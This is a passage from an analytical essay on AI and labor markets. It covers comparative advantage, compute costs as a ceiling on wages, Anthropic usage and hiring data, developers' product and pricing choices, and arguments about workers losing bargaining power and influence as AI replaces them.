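Wages across an economy can fall before AI can do every task. Korinek and Suh's *AGI Scenarios* (2024) describes a threshold of automation beyond which labor is no longer scarce, even though some tasks still need people. For example, AI might do nine-tenths of all tasks, and a tenth of the workforce might be enough for the rest. Everyone else would have to compete with AI or with the people who still have jobs, and pay would fall in either case.

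### Why Amodei expects AI to do all ten

Amodei tells the history of farming in much the same way. Seed drills and threshing machines took over parts of the job, so farmers became more productive at the rest and earned more. Farm employment collapsed only once tractors and combine harvesters did nearly all the work. Farmworkers then moved to factories and later to offices. He would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same course, and gives four reasons for calling it a "general labor substitute."

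One is the speed of AI progress. In two years, AI went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code of some engineers, and people cannot retrain that fast. Amodei accepts that this speed only makes the transition more painful and doesn't prevent the labor market from eventually recovering.

His point about breadth gives more support to premise 2, because it suggests that displaced workers may have no equivalent of the factory to move to. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law all need similar general abilities, so AI that can do one of them can probably do the others, as well as many of the new jobs that would otherwise replace them.

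Amodei also thinks AI is climbing a ladder of ability. It went from mediocre to strong to very strong at programming, and he sees the same progression starting in other office work. If he is right, AI will displace less able people in every occupation at once, and retraining won't help them much. But abilities don't form a single ladder, so someone AI easily outperforms at one task may still be good at something AI does badly. Brynjolfsson points out that a 1970s pocket calculator beats everyone at multiplication and that chimpanzees beat people at short-term memory. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale and none for storing long-term memories.

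The last reason is that people may not keep the tenth task for long. When someone invents a machine that makes widgets, a person may still have to load the raw material. If loading takes 1% of the effort of making widgets by hand, the same workers can make a hundred times as many. Earlier machines left people such tasks for decades, but AI companies train each new model to do what the last one couldn't.

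This is a good reason to expect AI to keep automating more tasks, but more training won't remove the legal and insurance rules that help keep radiologists employed.

Amodei replies to people who expect slow adoption that it will only delay AI's effect on work, because new companies built around AI can take customers from slow ones. The length of that delay is uncertain. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite a 2024 analysis of visual tasks, such as inspecting goods, that AI could already do. It estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Another of their examples is already out of date. They noted that the best AI scored 16% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, against 62% for the average person, and suggested that closing such gaps might take vastly more computing. Within a year, GPT-6 Astra scored 66% on the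 next version of the test.

### Comparative advantage

Even if AI did everything better than people, there might still be work for them. The reason is comparative advantage, a principle that the 19th-century economist David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. Suppose a law firm has one AI system and one employee:

| Output in one hour | Contracts drafted | Clients interviewed |
|---|---|---|
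| AI system | 100 | 20 |
| Employee | 1 | 1 |

The AI is better than an employee at both interviewing clients and drafting contracts. But the AI could draft five contracts in the three minutes it takes to do an interview, while an employee could draft only one in the time they take to do an interview. The firm therefore gets the most done if the employee interviews clients and the AI drafts contracts.

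This reasoning holds only if computing is scarce. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues similarly that radiologists should keep the tasks that need more context, because the computing needed for those tasks could instead diagnose thousands of other scans. If the law firm can rent a second copy of its AI for almost nothing, the three minutes the employee saves are worth almost nothing too.

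The employee's hour saves three minutes of computing, so its value to the firm depends on what the AI costs to run:

| Cost of running the AI for an hour | Most the firm would pay for an hour of interviewing |
|---|---|
| $400 | $20 |
| $40 | $2 |
| $4 | $0.20 |

The employee has the same comparative advantage in all three rows. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out that the principle shows which tasks each party should do to produce the most, not what anyone gets paid. Market wages can be too low to live on even without AI. The essay notes that about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet.

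Amodei adds that even small costs of dealing with people could outweigh the gains from hiring them once AI is thousands of times more productive. If payroll, insurance and supervision cost the law firm $3 for each hour someone works, it won't hire anyone to save $2 an hour on computing.

### The price of computing as a limit on wages

Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, turns this into a formula. Where an employer cares only about the output and AI can produce it just as well, the hourly wage $W$ can't stay above the cost of the computing that does the same work:

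$$W \le \lambda k r.$$

Here $r$ is the hourly rent for one AI chip, $k$ is the number of chip-hours per hour of AI work, and $\lambda$ is the number of hours of AI work that match one hour of human work.

Zhu assumes that a chip rents for $2 an hour and that a leading model needs one chip-hour per hour of work. If the person and the AI are equally productive, the person can earn at most $2 an hour. That limit falls to 10 cents on simple tasks that a small model can do with a twentieth of the computing. It rises to $10 if the person is twice as productive as the AI and the chip rents for $5 an hour. These figures are illustrations based on prices in 2024 and 2025.

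One of Zhu's examples is a junior paralegal who picks out clauses, compares contracts with templates and writes summaries. Law firms evidently still pay paralegals far more than $2 an hour, so the formula can't yet describe their whole job. This may be partly because someone has to check the AI's work. If a lawyer who costs $100 an hour needs 12 minutes to check an hour of the AI's work, checking raises the cost of that hour from $2 to $22. Zhu applies the limit only to tasks where AI is a substitute and expects people to move toward tasks where it isn't.

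The limit could also rise. Patel notes that renting an H100, a chip widely used for AI, costs more than it did three years ago, even though better chips now exist. Smarter models have made an hour on the chip more valuable. But wages depend on the cost of a piece of work, which can fall while rents rise if newer models need fewer chip-hours.

### An economy in which computing can do everything

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a whole economy. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) In his model, AGI exists when a finite amount of computing can do every kind of economically valuable work (not just most kinds), including physical work. The amount of computing then grows without limit.

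Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Growth can't continue unless bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, grows too or becomes infinitely valuable. Supplementary work, perhaps including hospitality and literature, can stay at a fixed amount without limiting growth. He shows that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while people alone may still do some of the supplementary work.

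Comparative advantage does not reserve any bottleneck work for people, because computing keeps growing and the number of people does not. If only people produced food, the economy would soon have far more of everything else than of food, and it would become profitable to use computing to produce food too. From then on, the price of computing would determine the value of a farmer's work. People who do supplementary work earn less than automating it would cost, since otherwise someone would automate it.

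Wages in this economy don't fall to zero, but they stop rising while output keeps growing. If $H$ is the computing it would take to reproduce everyone's work and $Q$ is all the computing there is, labor's share of income is at most

$$\frac{H}{Q + H}.$$

Labor's share approaches zero as $Q$ grows, though this could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second, and that all the world's computers managed about $10^{21}$ in 2023. Eight billion brains would perform at least $8 \times 10^{25}$, or 80,000 times as many. But AI may need much less computing than a brain for the same work, in which case labor's share would shrink sooner.

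Restrepo also finds that workers as a group earn more than they did before AGI. He argues that otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AI and go on working as before. Thompson and colleagues doubt this, because the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for land and materials. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but thinks it is limited, since AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He also compares against an economy that has no computing at all, so his result doesn't show that today's workers would gain.

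Particular workers can suffer large losses that the average doesn't show. If computing is plentiful and only the know-how is missing, workers with one task left that AI can't do may earn a large premium, then lose it as soon as AI learns that task. If computing is scarce, companies automate gradually and wages change more smoothly.

Thompson and colleagues suggest that an economy could grow without limit even if AI could do only some kinds of work, provided those were enough to sustain growth. A developer could then make human labor unnecessary for growth with AI that falls well short of doing all human work, though many people would keep their jobs.

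### Checking as the last human task

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) think the scarce input will be people's capacity to check AI's work. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time. They argue that chatbots and image generators spread quickly because a user can judge a reply or a picture in seconds. Checking whether an agent's month-long project was sound takes much longer.

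In their model, pay for any work that people can easily measure falls toward the cost of computing, however much training the work once took. The money goes instead to people who can vouch for results and accept liability for failures. AI would then substitute for those who do the work and complement those who check it.

But checking AI's work may not employ many people. If checking takes a tenth of the time the work used to take, the number of jobs holds steady only if demand for the work grows tenfold. Catalini and colleagues also expect human checking to decline gradually. People learn to check work by doing it as juniors, so companies that automate junior work stop producing future experts. Meanwhile, today's experts write down what they know, and developers use it to train AI to replace them.

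A company could also have one AI check another, though Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence when the two models share blind spots. Companies might also skip the check to save money, leaving customers or the public to suffer the consequences of mistakes.

### Work that people want done by people

Sometimes the customer wants a person and not just a result. Chess programs have played better than any human for decades, but fans still follow Magnus Carlsen. Thompson and colleagues give athletes as an example of workers whom no amount of computing could replace, because spectators pay to see human struggle.

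Restrepo disagrees in part because he thinks enough computing could make up for the missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that is available at any hour, never gets tired and knows its patient perfectly, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human one. Amodei is similarly skeptical, noting that many people already find AI more patient than a therapist. Their argument is much less convincing about sport, but it is convincing where people mainly want a result. Most parents of a sick child, for example, would accept whatever treatment worked best.

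Imas thinks performers are the wrong example. A doctor's work includes insurance forms and calls to pharmaceutical companies as well as seeing patients. AI might do everything except deliver the diagnosis and support the patient, and if patients will pay more for a human to do that part, the doctor still has a job. In one of his experiments, people bid real money for an art print. They offered much more if a person had made it than if AI had, but bids for the human print fell sharply when they heard there were 500 copies. The number of copies didn't affect bids for the AI print. Buyers seem to have valued a connection with the artist, which a mass-produced service might not offer even with a human involved.

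A mild preference for human work could, in theory, be enough to keep labor's share of income high. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell gives a consumer's satisfaction as

$$10(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L}),$$

where $K$ is the quantity of machine-made goods and $L$ the quantity of human work. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people at most one. If prices match what one more unit of each is worth to the consumer, labor's share of spending is

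$$\frac{Le^{-L}}{Le^{-L} + 10Ke^{-K}}.$$

With labor $L$ fixed at 1, labor's share rises from about 9% when capital $K$ is 1 to 52% when $K$ is 5 and 99% when $K$ is 10. Someone who already has warehouses full of cars, clothes and food would rather have a concert ticket than more of those goods.

Trammell nevertheless expects labor's share to fall, because machines will probably keep making new things that people want. He told Patel that an economist in medieval Mongolia might have predicted that people would get enough yogurt and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Human services also take up the customer's time. A rich person who prefers driverless taxis wouldn't take one with a driver even if it were free. And people want more of some goods, such as weapons, whenever their rivals have more. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation currently come to less than 0.6% of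 American GDP.

Competition from other workers, rather than the price of computing, limits wages for work that customers insist on having a person do. If millions of former office workers became tutors and musicians, pay would fall unless demand for lessons and concerts grew just as fast.

### Which objections survive at each level of capability

The objections to premise 2 drop out at different points as AI improves:

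| What AI can do | What can still keep people in work |
|---|---|
| Most of the tasks in each job | The remaining tasks, including checking, if demand grows enough |
| Every task in a job, but at a higher cost than a person | The lower cost of human labor |
| Every task in some jobs, cheaply | Jobs that AI still can't do |
| Every desk job, cheaply | Physical work, legal requirements and customers who want a person |
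| Every job, including physical work, cheaply | Legal requirements, customers who want a person, and comparative advantage at a wage that may be too low to live on |

AI could meet the charter's definition at the first level, where premise 2 may be false for most workers. Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker and Amodei's powerful AI would both be at the fourth level if they were cheap to run, where premise 2 is largely true of desk work. The legal requirements and customer preferences in the last two rows remain for as long as legislators and customers want them to, whatever AI can do.

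## How companies use AI at work, and what developers can choose

The steering argument's third premise is that employers will use capable AI instead of people, and that developers cannot or will not prevent this. Companies have used AI agents long enough to give some evidence of what employers do with them. What developers could do is harder to establish, because they may have options they haven't tried.

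### What the Anthropic Economic Index counts

The Economic Index is Anthropic's series of reports on how people use Claude. An AI model sorts samples of conversations by task and by how the user and Claude divide the work. A conversation counts as automation if the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input. The user may give a single instruction, such as "translate this document", or use a feedback loop, such as asking for an edit and then for a more casual tone. Augmentation covers conversations in which people learn something, develop a piece of work with Claude or have Claude check their work.

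Conversations in Claude's chat product have stayed fairly evenly split between augmentation and automation. Augmentation made up 52% of them in November 2025, down from 57% a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). Businesses that connect their own software directly to Claude delegate far more. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of this use as automation, compared with about 50% in chat.

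The latest report, from June 2026, rates how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, but its main text gives no new overall split (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the work on the same tasks. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so had a single human prompt. The Decoder reports that coding has been moving out of chat, so a steady share in chat could hide growing delegation overall.

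None of these figures counts jobs. When a program sends Claude an invoice, there is no back-and-forth, so the request looks like pure delegation even if a clerk reviews every result. A company might send 10,000 such requests and save only part of one clerk's week. An index like this could also miss job losses. At iKang, the health-check company, it might have recorded augmentation because a radiologist still read every scan, even though 240 posts disappeared.

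Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and linked their answers to their usage. One in ten thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job within a year, which is slightly below the usual American rate of job loss. Respondents worried more about others, and over a third gave a junior colleague a more than 60% chance of losing their job. The people who delegated most were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security.

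That optimism may not be representative of workers in general, because managers made up 23% of the respondents and computing specialists about 30%, far more than their shares of American employment. When a manager saves an afternoon by having Claude write a report, the junior analyst who used to write it loses that assignment.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Employment records are better evidence about jobs. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) introduced observed exposure, a measure that gives more weight to tasks people already hand over to Claude at work. According to TechInformed, language models could in theory do 94% of the tasks in computer and math occupations, but Claude covered only 33%.

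Massenkoff and McCrory found "no systematic increase in unemployment for highly exposed workers" since late 2022, as quoted in Rediff's *Anthropic Study* (2026). But they found suggestive evidence that employers had slowed hiring of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations.

A Stanford University team that included Erik Brynjolfsson reported a similar pattern in August 2025, using payroll records. Employment of early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers since companies began adopting AI widely, according to Fortune (2025). The decline was concentrated in occupations where people used AI mainly to automate tasks, as one would expect from the third premise.

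A rival explanation is that American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just as technology companies were concluding that they had hired too many people during the pandemic. Software jobs are both highly exposed to AI and sensitive to interest rates, so young programmers might have struggled anyway. The Stanford team partly addressed this by comparing workers at the same employer, since a company short of money should cut other staff too. But such a company may cancel new software projects first, which would reduce its need for junior programmers more than its need for junior accountants. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, notes that the researchers attribute the gap mostly to weaker hiring and leave open how much of it AI caused.

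Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked official records to surveys of Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. But their surveys ended in 2024, before companies had capable agents, so the result is better evidence about chatbots than about AI that can carry out a long task.

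### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs and hiring stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). That unemployment rate is hard to reconcile with mass replacement of workers by AI so far. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in July that AI had caused no material rise in unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, saw a sharp tension between this view and the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive.

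In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In January 2026 he agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. His forecast runs until 2030, so low unemployment in 2026 doesn't refute it.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That comes to

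$$\frac{208{,}000}{42} \approx 5{,}000$$

a month, when American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its trend, although laid-off graphic designers can't easily become electricians.

The count could be too high or too low. A chief executive whose sales are falling may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. Cutting jobs "because of AI" can also mean that a company needs money for AI, as when Meta cut staff to offset its spending, rather than that software took over the work. But companies that fear bad publicity may not mention AI when they announce layoffs. The count also excludes people whom employers would otherwise have hired.

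### Hiring less without firing anyone

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. Neely reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned, and most of the others came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. One company deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%.

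Ten companies hired more people because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools. Nine cut outside contractors in areas such as software, customer service and legal work, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026). Many of the contractors were abroad, as Faisal points out in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026). A contractor abroad who loses a client may also lose a job, but that job loss would not appear among the client's layoffs or in American unemployment figures.

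Anthropic chose the companies for variety, so these proportions aren't representative of the economy. Because Anthropic is their supplier, the interviewees might also have been more willing to praise the product or less willing to admit dismissing people. But the pattern is consistent with the research on young workers and with what the finance chief of the software company ServiceNow told investors, which was that because of efficiency gains "we're able to not hire as many people".

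### AI at work inside the developers

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This suggests that capable AI doesn't quickly replace its users, since AI developers' own staff should have been among the first replaced.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The State of AI points out that this figure measures what the engineers produced, not how many engineers Anthropic needs. At OpenAI, agents were working more hours than the staff by mid-August, but people still often had to step in on longer tasks.

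Anthropic has published the most about how its hiring has changed. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August, agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. This count covers interactive sessions that employees direct and assumes employees work a 40-hour week. The junior share of new technical staff fell from 27% to 9% over roughly a year and a half, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). In an April survey, roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams and one in five managers of software engineers said AI had led them to hire fewer people.

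Yet Anthropic tripled in size in a year. Technical staff went from 61% of employees to 56%, so for every 100 employees at the start, the number of junior technical staff went from roughly

$$100 \times 0.61 \times 0.21 \approx 13 \quad \text{to} \quad 300 \times 0.56 \times 0.14 \approx 24.$$

The periods behind these figures don't match exactly, but Anthropic evidently employs more junior technical staff than before, though they are a smaller share of the total. Few of its customers can expect to triple in size, and a company that shifted its hiring in the same way without growing would end up with far fewer junior staff.

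The employees who remain still have plenty to do. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agents waiting for a person account for 80% of the delays in Claude sessions, and that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents write. AI at Anthropic complements people who can direct it and judge its work. Hiring managers there now put more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical knowledge, which helps explain why beginners do worse.

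Researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's study shortly before the company's expected stock market listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). A company about to sell shares benefits if people believe its product does the work of many employees. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) objects that the study treats idle agents as a problem without asking whether keeping them busy helps the business. The hiring figures are harder to dismiss than the hours, because they record whom Anthropic hired.

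### Cutting costs or doing more

Amodei says a business can use AI for "cost savings", doing the same thing with fewer people, or for "innovation", doing more with the same number. He thinks developers have some room to steer customers toward innovation, because large companies adopt new technology clumsily and their early decisions affect later ones. But he concedes that the market will eventually produce both and that "any competitive AI company will have to serve some of both", so steering may only delay job cuts.

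Judging by the interviews, Anthropic's customers already lean toward innovation. According to Huxiu, 55% of the uses with an identifiable benefit increased output, 19% cut costs, and only 7% directly benefited employees. An executive at one company found that staff were hiding how much time Claude saved them so they could walk their dogs. Yet two-thirds of the same companies were hiring less.

The two findings are compatible because Amodei compares a company with its present staff, while the job market depends on whom it would otherwise have hired. Take a company with 100 employees that expects its sales to grow by 30%. Without AI it would need 130 people. If AI lets each person do 30% more, it needs

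$$\frac{130}{1.3} = 100.$$

The company does more with the same people, as Amodei recommends, and 30 people don't get a job there. To hire all 30, it would have to increase its sales by 69% instead of 30%, since $1.3 \times 1.3 = 1.69$. So innovation protects hiring only if AI brings the company a lot of business it would not otherwise have had.

### Whether competition removes the choice

A pessimist would say that developers have no real choice. If Anthropic refused to sell Claude to a company that planned to dismiss its accounts department, the company could buy a similar model from OpenAI or Google. The accountants would lose their jobs anyway, and Anthropic would lose the revenue. Employers also spend far more on salaries than on software, so taking over paid work is one attractive source of income for developers with enormous computing bills.

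A developer also cannot easily tell which customers are expanding and which are cutting back. A law firm that is opening new offices and one that is closing an office can use the same subscription to draft contracts. A customer may not know at first which it will do.

Charging more for AI that works alone would do little to stop employers from replacing workers once the AI can do a whole job cheaply. Suppose a clerk costs $80,000 a year and an AI that does the same job costs $5,000. If the developer doubles its price, the employer still saves $70,000 a year and will probably still replace the clerk. To change that decision, the developer would have to charge close to $80,000, and a competitor could easily undercut it.

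This reasoning is strongest for AI that can replace a worker with little change to the business, like Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker. It is weaker for most current products, because someone has to decide how they will fit into people's jobs. According to Faisal, the most valuable uses in Anthropic's interviews came from reorganizing work, such as letting one employee handle a process from start to finish or moving people to the decisions that models couldn't make. If those uses also earn the customer the most, a developer can recommend them without losing business to a competitor.

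### Design, pricing and advice

Product design affects how much people delegate. In sessions that used Anthropic's Sonnet models, Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher than chat on autonomy, so its more frequent use of Anthropic's most capable models doesn't fully explain why its users give Claude more independence. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. Part of the gap may exist because people who want to hand over a whole task choose Claude Code, but developers still decide whether a product shows users a draft halfway through or only the finished work.

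Developers could also design products to draw on the user's expertise. In another study of coding agents, Anthropic found that sessions succeeded more often when the user knew more about the subject, though experts did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge. If a product prompted users for that knowledge at the right moment, employers would have a reason to keep the people who have it.

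Pricing can also change the developer's incentives. If a customer pays $50 a month for each of 1,000 employees who use an AI tool, and then lays off 400 of them, the developer's monthly income from that customer falls from $50,000 to $30,000. The developer therefore has a reason to want them to keep their jobs. If the customer pays for each finished task instead, the developer earns more as the AI takes over more of the work. Charging per employee gets harder as agents start to work unattended, because each agent uses a lot of computing even when no employee is working with it.

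Developers probably have the best opportunity to influence how companies use AI when they help customers install it. The engineers OpenAI sends to businesses that adopt Frontier could suggest how to divide the work as well as how to connect the databases. One law firm in Anthropic's interviews found that Claude could draft documents that junior lawyers used to write. The firm now has junior and senior lawyers review the drafts together, so that the juniors still learn to judge them. Another company decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. Both companies use Claude, and either could have decided differently with the same model.

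A developer that wanted more jobs like those at the law firm could offer the law firm's arrangement as the standard one. But the developer can't make customers accept it, and a company in financial trouble will probably choose the cheaper arrangement whatever the developer recommends.

### How fast organizations change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks whose results people can verify and its performance on open-ended ones.

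Their view would predict the gap between the 94% of computing and math tasks that AI could in theory do and the 33% that Claude covered. It would also predict the situation at Anthropic, where even an unusually willing workforce can't keep up with its agents.

Anthropic's hiring is some evidence that an organization can change quickly if it wants to. The junior share of its technical hires fell by two-thirds in about a year and a half. The startups that Amodei expects to overtake slow adopters have no old organization to change, and one startup in the interviews said it would need four times as many people without AI. Still, most people work for existing companies, and a hospital is much harder to start than a software business.

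If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, the third premise overstates how automatically AI would replace workers. Employers would have years to decide how to reorganize, and legislators and unions would have time to influence those decisions. But developers would also have less influence, since what happened to a customer's staff would depend mostly on its managers and the rules they work under. Kapoor and his colleagues therefore emphasize reforming institutions.

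### What the companies say and what they do

Altman has said that OpenAI wants to augment people, not build entities that replace them, yet OpenAI invites businesses to "hire AI coworkers" and reports the hours of labor they save. His statement and this marketing don't strictly conflict, because a customer can use the saved hours to expand. But the statement doesn't specify any sale that OpenAI would turn down, so the company hasn't had to give anything up to keep to it so far. The statement is also less binding than the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and the companies abandoned that clause.

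Anthropic's actions match its statements more closely, at least if the statements are read literally. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the company "always does as much as it can" to help customers do more with their existing workforce, and few of the customers it interviewed had eliminated anyone's position. We can't tell how much of this was Anthropic's doing, since most businesses would rather grow than shrink. Anthropic has also promised substantial financial backing for its policy proposals on job displacement, and it published hiring figures that make its product look worse for young workers than its general statements do.

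The phrase "existing workforce" leaves out people seeking junior jobs, who have suffered most so far. For its own staff, Anthropic has an early warning system for jobs at risk, moves people into new roles and gives them shares in the company. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that these measures don't directly address the slowdown in junior hiring: "Employment protections for incumbents will not benefit those not hired to begin with."

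## What replacing workers would do to human influence

If AI replaced most workers, they would lose bargaining power as well as their salaries. Employers and governments now have to take some account of workers because workers could refuse to work. Some researchers count this loss of power among the catastrophic risks of AI, and think it could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner told it to do.

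### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence in which no AI has to seek power and nobody decides to hand it over. Most warnings about an AI catastrophe instead involve systems that suddenly turn on people.

They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a song spreads only if people sing it. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," and that countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power got better armies and more productive economies.

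Being needed for their work protects people only if they are free to stop working. Slaveholders needed the people they enslaved and treated them terribly. Still, a government that depends on its citizens' work has more reason to keep them healthy and educated than one that doesn't.

Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will become a better or cheaper alternative to people in almost every role that gives them influence, including making decisions, producing art and providing companionship. An AI developer could meet a work-based target without building a good companion. But soldiers, tax inspectors and journalists are paid workers, so the targets cover much of what states and cultures depend on.

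According to this argument, competition would push managers and governments to replace human workers with AI. Managers who keep human staff would lose customers to those who don't, and governments would face similar pressure from their rivals.

People could try to use one kind of influence to protect another, for example by voting for laws that protect their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to get harder. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and a state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to represent its citizens. This is probably the weakest step in their argument, because voters who still have power can make a government protect wages before AI companies become too influential to resist.

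The last claim is that people could not reverse the loss. Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period first, with cheap goods and perhaps luxury apartments for everyone. The danger would come later, when the machine economy has grown so much that people have to compete with machines for scarce land or energy. He gives a 70–80% chance that much of what people value will be destroyed by 2100. That figure apparently covers other routes to disaster, since he thinks the most likely course is partial disempowerment followed by a failure to control AI.

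Whether losing influence counts as an existential risk depends on whether the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that people might stay numerous and prosperous while permanently losing their influence over civilization, but points out that more automation alone does not establish this. People must also have lost any realistic means of regaining their influence.

### States that live on oil

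Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring them money and can threaten their hold on power. AI that replaces labor would remove the first reason and weaken the second.

Schools show how the first reason works. Suppose a year of school costs the government $12,000 per pupil and adds $50,000 to what the pupil earns over a lifetime. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back

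$$0.3 \times 50{,}000 = \$15{,}000,$$

so the school pays for itself. If AI holds down wages so that the year adds only $5,000, the government gets back $1,500. Parents would still want schools, but the treasury would no longer have a financial reason to agree with them.

Drago and Laine compare replacing workers with AI to what happens in rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other resources rather than from their citizens' work. These countries tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than others, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to run its army and ministries.

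*The Intelligence Curse* describes some large exceptions to this pattern. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea still had 109 infant deaths per 1,000 births in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that states like Oman were generous because the threat of revolt made rulers buy their people's support.

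People can do well in a state that doesn't need their work if its rulers fear them. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would last, because AI could help a government find rebels early, and cheap armed drones could defeat them. Weapons have changed the balance of power between rulers and people before. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, whereas iron armed whole armies, and Drago and Laine report that inequality fell as iron spread.

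Norway is the more hopeful exception. It was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue, so Norway shows that a democracy can share a windfall while it still needs its people. Full automation would be a harder test. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo, another of its examples, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes; Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a fairer comparison.

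*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues from the same comparison that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to do so. But it overstates the resource curse by claiming that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

### A strike when AI replaces tasks, jobs and organizations

Suppose a government cancels an election, and the 1,000 dockworkers at the country's main port stop work in protest. The government normally collects $2 million a day in customs duties there.

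If AI has replaced only tasks, it might plan the loading, check the paperwork and steer the cranes for most of each lift. Even if this is 60% of the work, no ship gets unloaded without some dockworkers, so the strike still closes the port and costs the government the full $2 million a day. The dockworkers could also refuse a single cargo, such as weapons for the police. People are still in charge of the work at this stage if they use their own judgment, but a dockworker who approves whatever the software suggests has already given up some influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world AI use, raises a similar concern about teams of people and AI that outcompete people working alone but produce work that reflects human values less well.

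If AI can replace whole jobs, the government can rent machines to unload the ships. At $150,000 a day, that is the most the strike can cost it. In general, strikers can cost an employer at most

$$L = \min(S, M),$$

where $S$ is the loss if the work stops and $M$ is the cost of having machines do it instead. This limit applies as soon as the machines are available, even if the port has not dismissed anyone. Dockworkers could therefore lose most of their bargaining power while they all still have jobs, and employment statistics would not show it.

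An automated port would still have human managers, and one of them would have to give the machines their instructions. That manager could refuse or call a newspaper. *Liberty by Design* argues that such people are an important restraint on the powerful, because employees sometimes reject unethical orders or expose them, and most soldiers would not fire on civilians.

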